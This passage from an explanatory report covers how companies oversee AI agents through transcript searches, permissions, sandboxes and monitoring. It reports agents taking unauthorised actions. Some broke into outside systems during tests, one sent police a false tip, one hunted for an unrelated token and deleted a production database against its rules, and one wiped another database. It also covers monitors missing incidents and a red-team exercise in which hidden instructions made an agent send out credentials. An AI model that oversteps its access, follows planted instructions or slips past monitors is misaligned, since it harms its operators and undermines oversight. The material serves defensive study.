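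The blogger thezvi (2026) argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that this episode counts against the report's claim that automated monitoring would reveal serious misbehaviour, because nobody at Anthropic noticed the break-ins until an event at another company prompted a search. The objection is strong, but thezvi overstates the numbers by writing that Claude had open internet access 141,006 times. Anthropic's figure counts the runs in which access was possible.

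The first search was also incomplete. In September, Anthropic reported that it had used AI agents to search the transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly, and that the agents had missed a set of runs that also had internet access. Staff found the missing set in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR. It contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic had held the record for about seven months and had missed it even when searching for this kind of event. Runs that take different routes can leave records in different stores, and a search covers only the stores that the searchers know about.

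Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, training environments and the logs of sub-agents. It worked in two stages:

1. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses. It passed on 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%.
2. Claude reviewed those 9.2 million for unauthorised actions.

The second search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. This is fairly good evidence that there were no other break-ins of that severity over the internet, because an agent that attacks an outside system will almost always leave an address in its transcript. It is weak evidence about harm that involves no outside address. If the shop ran the same first scan over its own records, the scan would discard the transcript of a wrongful credit, because the agent changed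 only the shop's own database.

People could not have done this work, because reviewers reading 50 sessions a week would need more than 3,500 years to read 9.2 million transcripts. But a company that uses models to read its records depends on what those models can detect. Anthropic tested new monitors on the three incidents from its July report. The monitors designed to read transcripts after the fact would have caught two incidents and missed the third, even with access to the whole transcript. Anthropic also wrote that improving monitoring becomes harder as models advance.

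As these searches show, the main benefit of storing activity that nobody reads at the time is being able to check it later for new concerns. When Anthropic sampled transcripts in the spring, it had no particular reason to look for signs of internet access. By July it did, and it could search its old records for them. It had no such records of the agent that deleted the jobs.

### A false tip to the police

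On 18 July 2026, five days before that search began, another Claude model submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide*, reports that Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One of the pages belonged to PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, a police site, and the model filled in a form saying it might have information about a case.

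Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip, according to Mitchell's *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that the company notified the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent the tip. The tip doesn't seem to have diverted police resources. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the submission of sensitive forms with several other kinds of unintended action and says that all the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact.

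The police had the tip from the day it arrived, but an ordinary web form does not identify the sender as an AI model, so they had no obvious way to tell that one had sent it. Anthropic evidently had a record of it too, because it could later name the model, the date and the task. During those 81 days, neither organisation's staff had read enough to explain the tip.

The wider search that Anthropic reported in September may not have helped much here, even if it included this transcript. Its purpose was to find incidents as severe as the break-ins, and a form on a public website is far less severe. The shop would face the same problem if it searched its records for stolen passwords and later learned that an agent had been sending customers the wrong apology. The evidence might be in the transcripts it had already searched, but the shop would have to search them again for the apology.

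A long delay also limits what an overseer can do. If the shop finds a wrongful credit after an hour, it can probably reverse it before the customer spends the money. After 81 days, the customer has probably spent it, and staff may have made further decisions based on the wrong balance. The shop could therefore set review deadlines as well as a sampling rate. For example, it could read every credit within a day and every stock change within a week.

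### Flags that people dismiss

A person can also see a correct flag and not act on it. Anthropic uses automated monitors to find faults in its training environments, such as tasks that a model can complete only by cheating. By spring 2026, staff were producing environments faster than the company could vet them, and a person had to review each one the monitors flagged. According to Anthropic, reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, and the faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

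These monitors had worked, so wider coverage would not have helped. It could even have made things worse by leaving the same number of reviewers less time for each flag. Anthropic responded by stopping changes to its production environments for about a month in April. During that time, it flagged over 10% of them and reinstated each one only after a repair. It is also tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. The shop could do something similar on a small scale by requiring a written reason for each dismissal and having a second person check a few of the dismissals every week.

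### Patterns across many actions, and how long to keep them

Some errors can't be detected by looking at any single action. Suppose a fault in the complaints queue sends the same complaint to the shop's agent every night, and the agent credits the customer 40 euros each time. After 40 nights the customer has received 1,600 euros, yet each credit matches a real complaint and is below the 50-euro limit. A monitor that samples 0.2% of actions and reads each one separately has about an 8% chance of sampling any of these credits, and would probably approve the one it saw. It would need to sample at least two to notice the repetition, and the chance of that is about 0.3%. A simple query that adds up credits by customer over the complete record would reveal the fault in the first week.

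According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic has a similar reason for moving towards keeping customers' data from its most capable models for 30 days. Some attacks consist of requests that look harmless one at a time. The company has seen attackers use a stolen account or key against the customer who owned it, and it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests. The change is unwelcome to customers who chose Anthropic because it would keep none of their data.

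Thirty days is long enough to connect requests from one attack, but Anthropic would have lost the evidence of the incidents it discovered in 2026 if it had deleted the transcripts that soon. It found the April break-ins after about three months, the January one after about seven, and the police tip after more than two. A company that reads only a small sample of its agents' activity at the time therefore needs to keep the rest for longer, even though complete records create privacy and security risks.

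## Permissions and blast radius

An agent's blast radius is everything it could damage with its access. Permissions limit this damage in advance, even on routes that no monitor covers, whereas monitors detect most harm only after the agent has done it. Companies can often greatly reduce the blast radius without changing the agent.

### Working out what an agent can reach

Access forms chains. If an agent can read a file that contains a password, it can also get into whatever that password opens, and it may find another password there. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in agents, describes definitions of blast radius based on a permission graph. The points of the graph are users, programs, credentials and resources, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first gives access to the second. An overseer can work out the blast radius in four steps:

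1. List the credentials the agent holds.
2. Add every resource those credentials open.
3. Add any credentials stored in those resources.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until nothing new appears.

*Coding Agents Aren't Enough!* (2026), which tests agents on cloud-security investigations, treats reach in the same way. It points out that underestimating reach is worse than overestimating it, because an underestimate leads staff to neglect the asset that matters most, while an overestimate leads to some unnecessary caution.

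It is easy to underestimate an agent's blast radius because some of the connections that extend it are hard to notice. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* reports on one kind, the junction, which is a link that makes a folder stored in one place appear inside another. A program that follows junctions when it deletes a folder can therefore delete files stored elsewhere.

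Jarmak (2026) writes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that an agent's blast radius follows from its effective capabilities, and that a warning in the prompt doesn't remove any of them.

### Three versions of the shop

Suppose the shop keeps five kinds of data: customer balances, orders, stock counts, supplier payments and staff records. The complaints agent needs only the first three. The permission graph depends on which credentials the shop gives it:

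```
Monolith with one database account
  agent -> database password -> balances, orders, stock,
                                supplier payments, staff records

Microservices with a narrow token for each service
  agent -> billing token     -> balances
  agent -> orders token      -> orders
  agent -> inventory token   -> stock

Microservices that all accept one shared token
  agent -> shared token      -> balances, orders, stock,
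                                supplier payments, staff records
```

The agent can reach three of the five kinds of data with narrow tokens, and all five with the database password or the shared token. Splitting the application into services therefore doesn't reduce the kinds of data the agent can reach unless the shop also splits the credentials. The shared token may still be somewhat safer than the database password, because a billing service might offer a way to issue credits but no way to erase every balance. That advantage disappears if the services also offer deletion.

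The narrow tokens protect the other data only as long as the agent can't find a broader one. Suppose the agent can read files on the inventory server, and a deployment script there contains an administrator's token that every service accepts. The agent can then reach five kinds of data instead of three, although nobody changed its permissions.

### Failure rates and possible damage

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides the risk of deploying an agent into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better models and safeguards have steadily reduced the likelihood, but the possible damage grows as agents get more access. Anthropic now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, something it would have refused outright to do a year earlier.

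A rough formula for the expected loss is:

*expected loss = number of actions × failure rate × average damage per failure*

Suppose the shop's agent takes 100,000 actions a year, one in 10,000 goes badly wrong, and each failure costs 1,000 euros. The expected loss is 10,000 euros a year. The next year, a better model halves the failure rate, but the shop also lets the agent pay suppliers, so an average failure now costs 4,000 euros. The expected loss doubles to 20,000 euros. If the shop also gives the agent twice as much work, which is likely once it trusts the agent more, the expected loss rises to 40,000 euros.

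An agent's failure rate can fall fast enough to outweigh the risk of wider access. But a lower rate doesn't change the worst case, and a small company may not survive losing its order database even once. The chance of a failure also grows over many attempts. Anthropic reports that in a test of attacks that plant hidden instructions, attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time with a single attempt, but 5–6% of the time when attackers could adapt over 100 attempts.

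### Least privilege

The standard remedy is the principle of least privilege, which gives each user or program only the access it needs for its job. Few organisations achieve it, and the excess access persists because its holders never use most of it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis in which accounts across several clouds used only 1% of their permissions, and another in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more access than they needed.

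Permissions are harder to limit for an agent than for an ordinary program. An ordinary program does a fixed set of things, so its developers can list the permissions it needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) argues that a language model is more like all possible programs at once, and notes that agents typically have access to all their tools, whether or not the current task needs them.

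*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which a company can narrow an agent's access. In the shop, they could look like this:

| Level | Restriction on the complaints agent |
|---|---|
| **Tools** | It has no tool for changing prices. |
| **Use of a tool** | It can issue a credit only while it is working on an open complaint. |
| **Arguments** | The credit can't exceed 50 euros and must go to the customer who complained. |
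| **Data returned** | It can read the order but not the customer's card number. |
| **Delegation** | A sub-agent that handles refunds can't also change orders. |

Delegation needs particular care because a chain of agents can be long. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes that each agent can pass on only part of its own authority. Every resource gets a damage score between 0 and 1, and every agent gets a budget that its actions use up. An agent can affect a resource only if the resource is within its scope and the score doesn't exceed the agent's remaining budget. Suppose the refunds agent has a budget of 0.3 and has used 0.2. It can still issue a credit with a score of 0.05, but it can't delete a table with a score of 0.9. Because neither scope nor budget can grow along the chain, no sub-agent's blast radius can exceed its parent's. These limits apply only to authority that agents pass to each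 other, so they don't cover what a sub-agent could do with an administrator's token it finds in a file.

Agents don't reliably choose suitable tools, even when they are available. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites tests on 544 scenarios, in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with unnecessary privileges in more than 30% of cases. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tries to change this with training that teaches agents to treat broader privileges as a last resort, and with instructions in the prompt, such as to retry a failed tool at the same privilege level before moving to a more powerful one. This may make misuse less likely, but the agent can still use the powerful tool, so the blast radius is the same.

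Permissions can also be too narrow. If the shop caps credits at 20 euros, the agent can't settle the complaint about the lamp, and an impatient clerk may give it an administrator's password to get the work done. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore recommends measuring the wrongful refusals, delays and burden on users that a restriction causes, as well as the attacks it prevents.

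Some jobs need dangerous permissions. In *InfraBench* (2026), a test of agents that maintain servers, some agents had to repair a Cassandra database, which keeps copies of its data on several machines. In some attempts, they deleted live copies or reset a machine to force a recovery. A company can't easily prevent this by removing the permission to delete data, because legitimate repairs may need it.

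### Ways to narrow a credential

A short-lived token limits how long a lost or forgotten credential is dangerous. If a developer leaves a one-hour token in a file, an agent that finds it the next day can't use it. But the token gives no protection while it is valid, and an hour is enough time for an agent to delete a database, so a company also needs a way to cancel a token early. Anthropic gives each session of Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, a token with reduced permissions, which Anthropic can revoke without affecting the user's own token.

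An agent with read-only access can investigate a complaint but cannot change an account balance. Anthropic says companies can deploy such an agent far more broadly than one that writes to a production database. A read-only agent could still leak customers' addresses, so its access needs limits too.

Separate accounts for production and testing prevent some disasters. If an agent with a test password tries to connect to the production database by mistake, the database rejects the login and returns an error. This works only if the two databases have different passwords and the agent can't find the production one.

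Partitioning access limits how many customers one failure can affect. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of a permission graph in which the agent acts for whichever user has logged in, and user A can open A's calendar but not B's. In the shop, a token for complaint 7731 could give access to only customer 8812's records. If the shop has 10,000 customers, a mistake with that token affects at most one of them.

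Rate limits restrict how quickly damage accumulates. If the agent can issue at most 20 credits an hour, each of up to 50 euros, it can't give away more than 1,000 euros an hour. But a rate limit doesn't prevent a single destructive request. Railway's *Public API* documentation lists a limit of 10,000 requests an hour for customers on its Pro plan, and an agent can delete a volume with one request.

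A monolith can have many of these restrictions through database roles, which are accounts with different permissions on the same database. Others need code between the agent and the database:

| Restriction | Can a database role provide it? |
|---|---|
| **Read-only access** | Yes |
| **Access to certain tables** | Yes |
| **Access to one customer's rows** | Yes, in databases such as PostgreSQL that support rules for individual rows |
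| **Separate production and test accounts** | Yes, with separate databases and passwords |
| **Short-lived access** | Partly. A password can have an expiry date, but another program has to issue a new one for each task. |
| **A ceiling of 50 euros per credit** | Only if developers add rules inside the database |
| **A limit of 20 credits an hour** | Not directly. Databases usually limit connections, not business actions. |
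| **Keeping one module's password from the others** | No. Modules in one process share memory, so this needs a separate service. |

The shop could therefore give the complaints agent the same reach in a monolith as it would have with three narrow tokens, by assigning it a role that covers only the tables for balances, orders and stock. To enforce the limits on credits, the shop could put one small service in front of the monolith and let the agent issue credits only through it, without dividing the rest of the application.

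A service boundary matters more when the agent can change or run the application's own code. In a monolith, such an agent can use whatever database account the application uses. In the distributed shop, an agent that can change only the inventory code gets only the inventory service's credentials, provided each service has its own.

### Failures that spread between services

A permission graph contains the resources an agent can act on directly. An action can also damage services the agent can't access if they depend on the one it changed. If the agent restarts the inventory service at a busy time, the order service may time out while waiting for stock counts, which would prevent customers from checking out.

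*Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) presents GuardedAct, a system that estimates this kind of damage before an agent repairs a live service. It simulates the proposed action, *a*, and computes:

*B(a) = Σ w(s) × p(s | a)*

The sum covers every service *s* within three steps of the target in the dependency graph. The weight *w*, from 0 to 1, reflects how much traffic the service handles. The value *p* is the fraction of the simulated period in which the service is degraded, meaning that its slowest requests take over 50% longer than before or its error rate rises by more than five percentage points.

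Suppose inventory, with a weight of 0.3, is down for the whole period. Orders, with a weight of 0.8, and complaints, with a weight of 0.1, are each degraded for half of it. The score is 0.3 + 0.4 + 0.05, or 0.75. The agent's token covers only inventory, but 60% of the estimated damage falls on the other two services.

GuardedAct stops at three steps because, in a pilot study, effects further away made up less than 2% of the total degradation. That may not hold for systems with a different structure, and the estimate can only include dependencies that engineers know about. In May 2026 Railway had a major outage even though it had spread its systems over its own hardware and two cloud providers. According to Latent Space's *Railway* (2026), the mechanism for locating customers' programs still unintentionally depended on Google's cloud. A graph drawn from Railway's plans would have omitted that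 dependency.

Failures spread in a monolith too. If an agent with access to a single table runs a very slow query, it can use up the processing power that every other part of the application needs. Limits on query time and connections reduce this risk, but the database remains a shared point of failure. Services with their own databases are better protected against such overloads, as long as they don't all call the overloaded service.

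### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS, the Railway customer that lost a production database in April 2026, is a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the staging environment, where the company tests changes before release. The agent encountered a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway.

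The agent didn't have a token for this, so it searched for one and found it in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of its services. With a single request, the agent deleted the volume that held the production database, which also deleted the backups. The deletion took nine seconds. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates it to Friday, 24 April.

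When asked to explain, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It also listed the safety rules it had broken, including one against running destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Whatever its reasons, the deletion shows that the rules in its prompt hadn't limited its access.

Reports differ about the credential. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, calls it a key for AWS, Amazon's cloud, and writes that the agent looked for the backups afterwards. Crane and Abdelwahab, who wrote Railway's account, both describe a Railway token and reproduce the same single request, so their version is much more reliable.

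Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a narrower token. Crane writes that Railway's tokens had no limits by operation, environment or resource, so every token had full authority. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, but that this one had access to the whole account, the widest scope available, and that Railway's process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. An older support thread, pascal's *API key with restricted scope?*, supports Railway's claim that narrower tokens existed. In a reply, someone confirmed that keys for a single project worked with the same interface.

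Crane's complaint about operations is stronger. Railway's documentation describes account, workspace and project tokens, which differ in where they work but not in which operations they permit. A project token for staging would have kept the agent out of production. But PocketOS may have needed the token to manage domains in production, and a production token might still have allowed the deletion. Railway also offers access through OAuth, which has separate levels for viewers, members and administrators, and uses tokens that expire after an hour.

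The accounts also differ on the backups. Crane says Railway kept them in the same volume as the data, and quotes its documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups." Abdelwahab says the deletion cascaded to the backups and made them look unavailable in Railway's interface. Either way, the newest backup PocketOS could use was three months old.

On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars, but the firms had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored the old backup, and Crane spent the day helping its customers reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't say whether it could recover the data. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway had recovered it. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) describes the recovery as apparently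 complete, and Abdelwahab says PocketOS has all its data back.

PocketOS was fortunate that Railway kept separate disaster-recovery copies. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), another customer asked about a volume deleted eleven days before the PocketOS incident, and a Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent. In *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, a third customer had erased data with a database command and asked for the help PocketOS had received. Someone replied that the cases were very different, because Railway's safeguards were for events such as the deletion of a whole volume.

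The account-wide token let a staging task reach production, but the storage design determined the extent of the loss, because it let one request remove both the database and the customer's access to its backups. If the token hadn't covered the backups, PocketOS could have lost only the data added since the latest backup, instead of going a weekend without three months of bookings. Jarmak describes the same flaw in a database incident where one failure could reach both the original and the recovery data.

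This deletion didn't depend on whether PocketOS's application was a monolith, because the agent acted on the hosting account underneath it. If a company runs thirty services in one account, an account-wide token works like the shop's shared token. An agent with that token could delete all thirty databases, even if every service carefully checked its own callers.

### A production database mistaken for a disposable one

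Three months later, another agent erased a production database using a credential its user had deliberately given it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) dates the case to 28 July and relies on the developer's own report. Antipov (2026) gives a fuller account in Russian in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*. The developer had connected Claude Opus 5 directly to a personal website's production database and let it run commands and repair the database's structure.

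The agent used Prisma, a tool that manages database changes. To plan a change, the agent's version of Prisma replayed all earlier changes in a "shadow database", a disposable copy. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) explains that Prisma wiped this copy at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. Prisma usually created the copy itself, but many hosting companies don't allow that, so users had to enter a database address by hand. The agent entered the address of the production database.

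Prisma emptied all 22 tables in the database, deleting data that included the site's users, reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. It then began to rebuild the database from outdated files. Two tables disappeared because those files didn't include them. The agent then stopped and told the developer that it had destroyed the database. According to *What Happens When You Let an AI Touch Production* (2026), the episode took about ten minutes. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content from backups and other sources.

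The loss was this extensive because the database account had permission to drop every table. If the account had been able to read the tables but not drop them, the same mistaken address would have produced an error. A separate test database with its own password, and no production address in the agent's files, would probably have prevented the mistake. At PocketOS, separate staging credentials would have helped only if the agent couldn't also find the account-wide token.

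An agent can also cause damage because of a mistake made outside it. Fortune (2026) reports that the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when a setup error on a new laptop left the automation unable to distinguish the live system from what was safe to delete. It erased the live system, including a database with years of course data. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a collection by the security vendor Cyera, lists 188 cases in which agents caused damage without any attacker.

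Madden, writing for Prisma's makers, blames tools more than agents. Prisma 8 no longer uses a shadow database. Each database now has a marker that records the version of its structure, and a planned change runs only if the marker matches the version the change was planned for. This makes it much harder to apply a change to the wrong database by accident. But Madden concedes that no tool can stop a program with the production credentials from connecting directly and running any command.

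## Sandboxes, and what isolation hides from overseers

The agent that deleted PocketOS's database used a token from a file unrelated to its task. A sandbox that hides such files can prevent this kind of accident even if nobody has limited the token's permissions. But the sandbox also blocks many of the tools that overseers use to watch the agent.

### What a sandbox restricts

A program opens files, starts other processes and sends data over a network by making system calls, which are requests to the operating system's kernel. A sandbox limits which of these requests succeed. In the shop, it could let the agent's shell tool write only to one working folder, hide other programs' processes, and allow connections only to the shop's own services. It wouldn't stop the agent from issuing a wrongful credit, because the agent needs the connection to billing to do its job. gVisor's *Security Model*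 warns that a sandbox "is not a substitute for a secure architecture."

The lightest technique runs the agent's commands on the host's ordinary kernel and uses operating-system rules to block some of their system calls. Programs run at nearly full speed, but they share a kernel with everything else on the machine. gVisor, an open-source sandbox project, describes a program confined this way as one system call away from compromising the host, since a flaw in any permitted call may be enough. gVisor also points out that good rules are hard to write for programs that aren't known in advance, and an agent writes new programs all the time.

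gVisor's own technique puts a second kernel, the Sentry, between a container and the host. When a command in the container makes a system call, the Sentry handles it and makes only a small set of calls to the host's kernel. An attacker would need to exploit both kernels, which share no code. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a security design for healthcare agents, puts the cost at 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection and 20 to 40% on sequential file reads. The agents' model calls took 500 to 3,000 milliseconds, so users would hardly notice.

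A virtual machine (VM) has its own complete kernel, and a program called a hypervisor controls its access to the hardware. VMs provide very strong isolation, but the host has to reserve memory for each one and wait for it to start. Stripped-down versions, called microVMs, reduce this overhead. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) gives start-up times in the low hundreds of milliseconds for Firecracker, a program that runs microVMs. According to *SideKernel* (2026), Amazon uses Firecracker for some of its cloud services, and the agent platforms E2B and Vercel Sandbox also use microVMs. *Sandlock* (2026) argues that even a microVM's overhead can be too much for a Python command that runs for 50 milliseconds, and uses operating-system rules instead, aiming to start in under 10 milliseconds.

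| Technique | What separates the agent's code from the host | Main cost | What ordinary monitoring tools on the host can record |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Operating-system rules** | Restrictions in a shared kernel | Writing suitable rules | The agent's processes, files and connections |
| **Container with an intercepting kernel** | A second kernel that runs as an ordinary program | Slower file access, and some programs don't work | Little, unless the second kernel exports its events |
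| **Virtual machine** | A separate kernel and a hypervisor | Memory and start-up time | One process, the VM itself |

A sandbox's strength also depends on how it is implemented. gVisor cautions against assuming that virtualization hardware alone makes a system safer, because the software that imitates a VM's devices can have its own flaws.

### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses each technique in a different product, and explained its choices in an engineering account in May 2026.

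The chat service claude.ai runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers, with a temporary file system for each session. The container is separate from the user's computer and any passwords and keys on it. Code that goes wrong can damage the session's own files, but it would have to break out of the container to harm Anthropic's infrastructure or another customer. The drawback is that the agent can't work directly on the user's files or keep a workspace from one session to the next.

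Claude Code runs on a developer's own machine, where it needs more access. Its sandbox uses operating-system rules that let the agent read files and write inside its workspace, but deny network access by default. According to Anthropic's documentation, the rules also cover any programs that a command starts. A process outside the sandbox controls whether the rules apply to each command. According to Anthropic, a hidden instruction or a tired user's approval can therefore cause a command to run without these rules.

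The developer's credentials are often on the same machine, in files the agent may be able to read. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup but told it to read the employee's Amazon cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, so the model's defences had nothing suspicious to detect. Anthropic concluded that only file restrictions and egress controls would have prevented this. The possible damage therefore extends beyond the workspace to any secret the agent can both read and send.

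Anthropic built Claude Cowork for office workers, who often can't judge whether a shell command is safe. Its first version ran entirely inside a VM on the user's computer. The VM could access only two of the computer's folders, one the user chose to share and Claude's settings folder. Credentials stayed in the host's keychain, and the VM received only the reduced session token described earlier. Code in the VM could still damage the shared folder, though Cowork can make a folder read-only or prevent deletions in it. Cowork also has to follow links, including Windows junctions, before it checks whether a path is allowed, because a link inside the shared folder could lead to files outside it.

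Anthropic later took much of Cowork out of the VM, because a fault at start-up made the whole product unusable. According to Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview*, only shell commands and code that Claude writes now run in the VM. The agent loop, the file tools and web fetches run directly on the user's computer, where a permission system in the application limits them. Anthropic says the change had minimal impact on security, since the VM still confines the code. But an overseer can no longer assume that the VM contains everything Cowork does, and protection for the file tools depends on the permission system working correctly.

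### What the company's security software can't see

Many companies install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software on employees' computers. It records processes, files and connections, and raises an alarm when they look dangerous. When companies evaluated Cowork, their security teams asked why this software couldn't monitor activity inside it. Cowork runs in a virtual machine, and EDR software on the host can detect that machine as a process but can't inspect the programs running in it.

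When the agent runs the shop's old stock script directly on a server, the operating system records the write to the price file and the upload to the supplier. If the agent runs the script in a VM, a monitoring program on the host no longer receives those events. AgentSight's probes in the host's kernel would miss them too, because the VM has its own kernel.

gVisor containers can hide activity in a similar way. Their processes don't appear in the host's process list, because the Sentry keeps its own. As InfoQ (2022) reports, the monitoring tool Falco couldn't work with gVisor before version 0.32.1, since gVisor intercepted events before they reached the host's kernel. Engineers at Google and the security company Sysdig solved this by having gVisor send its own record of system calls to Falco. They restored visibility without weakening the sandbox, but only because somebody built a deliberate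 channel for the events.

In May, Anthropic offered Cowork's customers event logs that administrators could retrieve afterwards, and conceded that this wasn't the same as live monitoring. If a script uploads the stock list at 2:05 and an administrator retrieves the log at 3:00, the log may help explain the upload, but it's too late to stop it.

Anthropic has since narrowed the gap. *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* describes a real-time stream of events, including tool calls, connected folders and approvals. All events from one prompt share an identifier. Cowork sends no events until an administrator sets a destination, and current versions omit prompts, replies and tool inputs unless the customer turns them on. With those left off, the security team could learn that a shell command ran and succeeded, but not what the command was.

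Another source is the transcript of each session that Anthropic keeps on its servers, where code in the VM can't edit it after the session. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, business customers can retrieve these transcripts, which include prompts, replies and tool activity, through a service still in beta.

Even with both sources, the gap between intent and effects remains. The recorded events listed on the two Anthropic pages don't include the processes that a command starts inside the VM, so an overseer would probably have no record of the stock script's write to the price file.

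Anthropic also gave up some isolation to make tools easier to inspect. Local tool servers, programs that connect the agent to things like databases, originally ran inside Cowork's VM, where they were harder to audit and sometimes broke when the VM was updated. Some had to run on the host because they worked with other programs there. Anthropic moved them all to the host, so security software can now inspect them like any other program the user installs. But the VM no longer limits the damage from a faulty or malicious server, so administrators have to decide which ones to allow.

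That trade makes sense when a company can review a tool server once and then keep the same version. But an agent may write a new script for every task, and nobody will have read it before it runs. Such code benefits most from isolation, even if isolation makes the code harder to observe.

### Where to place the sensors

The conflict between isolation and visibility is much older than AI agents. Garfinkel and Rosenblum described it for programs that detect intruders in their 2003 paper, *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection*. They explain that a detector on the monitored machine has an excellent view, but an intruder who takes over the machine can disable the detector or make it report falsehoods. A detector on the network is much harder to attack, but it can only infer what happens inside the machine from the machine's traffic.

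Their solution was to run the monitored machine as a VM and put the detector outside it, with access through the hypervisor to all of the VM's memory. An intruder therefore can't hide a process just by altering the VM's own process list. But the detector gets raw memory instead of a list of files and processes, and has to interpret it using knowledge of the VM's operating system. An intruder who changes that system can mislead the detector. *RealmEye* (2026) explains that the method also fails in confidential VMs, because they are designed to keep their contents private even from the hypervisor.

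If the shop ran the stock script in a VM, sensors in different places would record different parts of the same event:

| Sensor | What it could record about the script | Could the script interfere with it? |
|---|---|---|
| **Harness, outside the VM** | The command and the reply "1 item updated" | It could print a false reply, but couldn't edit the stored record |
| **Security program inside the VM** | Every process, the write to the price file and the upload | Yes, if it gained administrator rights in the VM |
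| **Detector using the hypervisor** | Processes and memory, after interpretation | Only by misleading the detector or exploiting a flaw in the hypervisor |
| **Network proxy on the host** | The supplier's address, and the content if the proxy can decrypt it | It could disguise the content, but couldn't edit the proxy's log |
| **Shop's database** | The new stock count | Not if it lacks permission to change the log |

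No single sensor is enough. The two most worth having are the harness's record and the network proxy, because they sit outside the VM and cover both the request and any data that leaves. A security program inside the VM adds the detail they lack. It should send each event out immediately, so that a script that later disables the program can't erase the events already sent. If events stop arriving while the VM is still running, the overseer should treat that as an alarm.

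With gVisor, the intercepting kernel can do much of this work. gVisor's *Runtime Monitoring* describes how system calls and other events are streamed to a separate process outside the sandbox. One such process can serve many sandboxes on the same machine. *Threat Detection in gVisor* (Voznika, 2022) gives an example in which an attacker takes over a web server, writes a script and tries to make it executable. The web server never does this in normal operation, so the monitoring process raises an alert and can stop the container. An agent's normal behaviour is much more varied than a web server's, and a coding agent makes files executable all the time. The shop would get the same visibility but would need different rules, such as an alert for any write to the price file while the agent is working on a complaint.

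Overseers also have to decide what happens when a sensor fails. Garfinkel and Rosenblum point out that when a detector on an ordinary machine crashes, the machine usually keeps running unwatched, whereas a hypervisor can pause the VM until the detector restarts. Tracekit Box, Ghosh's open-source system, similarly stops an agent's sandbox if it can't save a required record. AgentTrace instead lets the agent continue. Stopping is safer for an agent that can delete data, but then a full disk on the logging server can halt the shop's complaints work.

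Tracekit Box also shows how to put sensors at every exit. Each job runs in a microVM without a network card. Commands that the host starts in the VM, outside connections, and the agent's changes to files must all pass through a program on the host. A separate program that the agent can't reach decides on each of them and signs the decision. The agent holds placeholders instead of real passwords, and the host swaps in the real password only in requests to the intended destination.

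Ghosh ran 13 tests on a real machine, including attempts to reach a forbidden address and to send a secret in the wrong part of a request, and all 13 passed. The tests show that the exits work as designed, but not that an overseer reading the records would recognise a harmful job. The records also omit processes that a command starts inside the VM, unless those processes use an exit. If the stock script ran in Tracekit Box, the record would show the upload but not the steps inside the VM.

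### What an allowed destination permits

Egress control limits where a sandboxed program can send data. The program has to go through a proxy, which compares each destination with an allowlist. A simple comparison of names is easy to get around, so Tracekit Box takes several steps for a host on its list:

1. The proxy looks up the host's network address itself. The VM can't make its own lookups, which a program could otherwise use to send out data hidden in the names it asks for.
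2. It refuses addresses inside the company's network, as well as the special addresses that cloud servers use to get information about themselves, which can include credentials.
3. The signing program decides whether to allow the connection and records the decision.
4. The proxy connects to the exact address it checked, so nobody can redirect the name to another machine in the meantime.
5. If the connection is encrypted, the proxy checks that the server name in its opening message matches the requested host.

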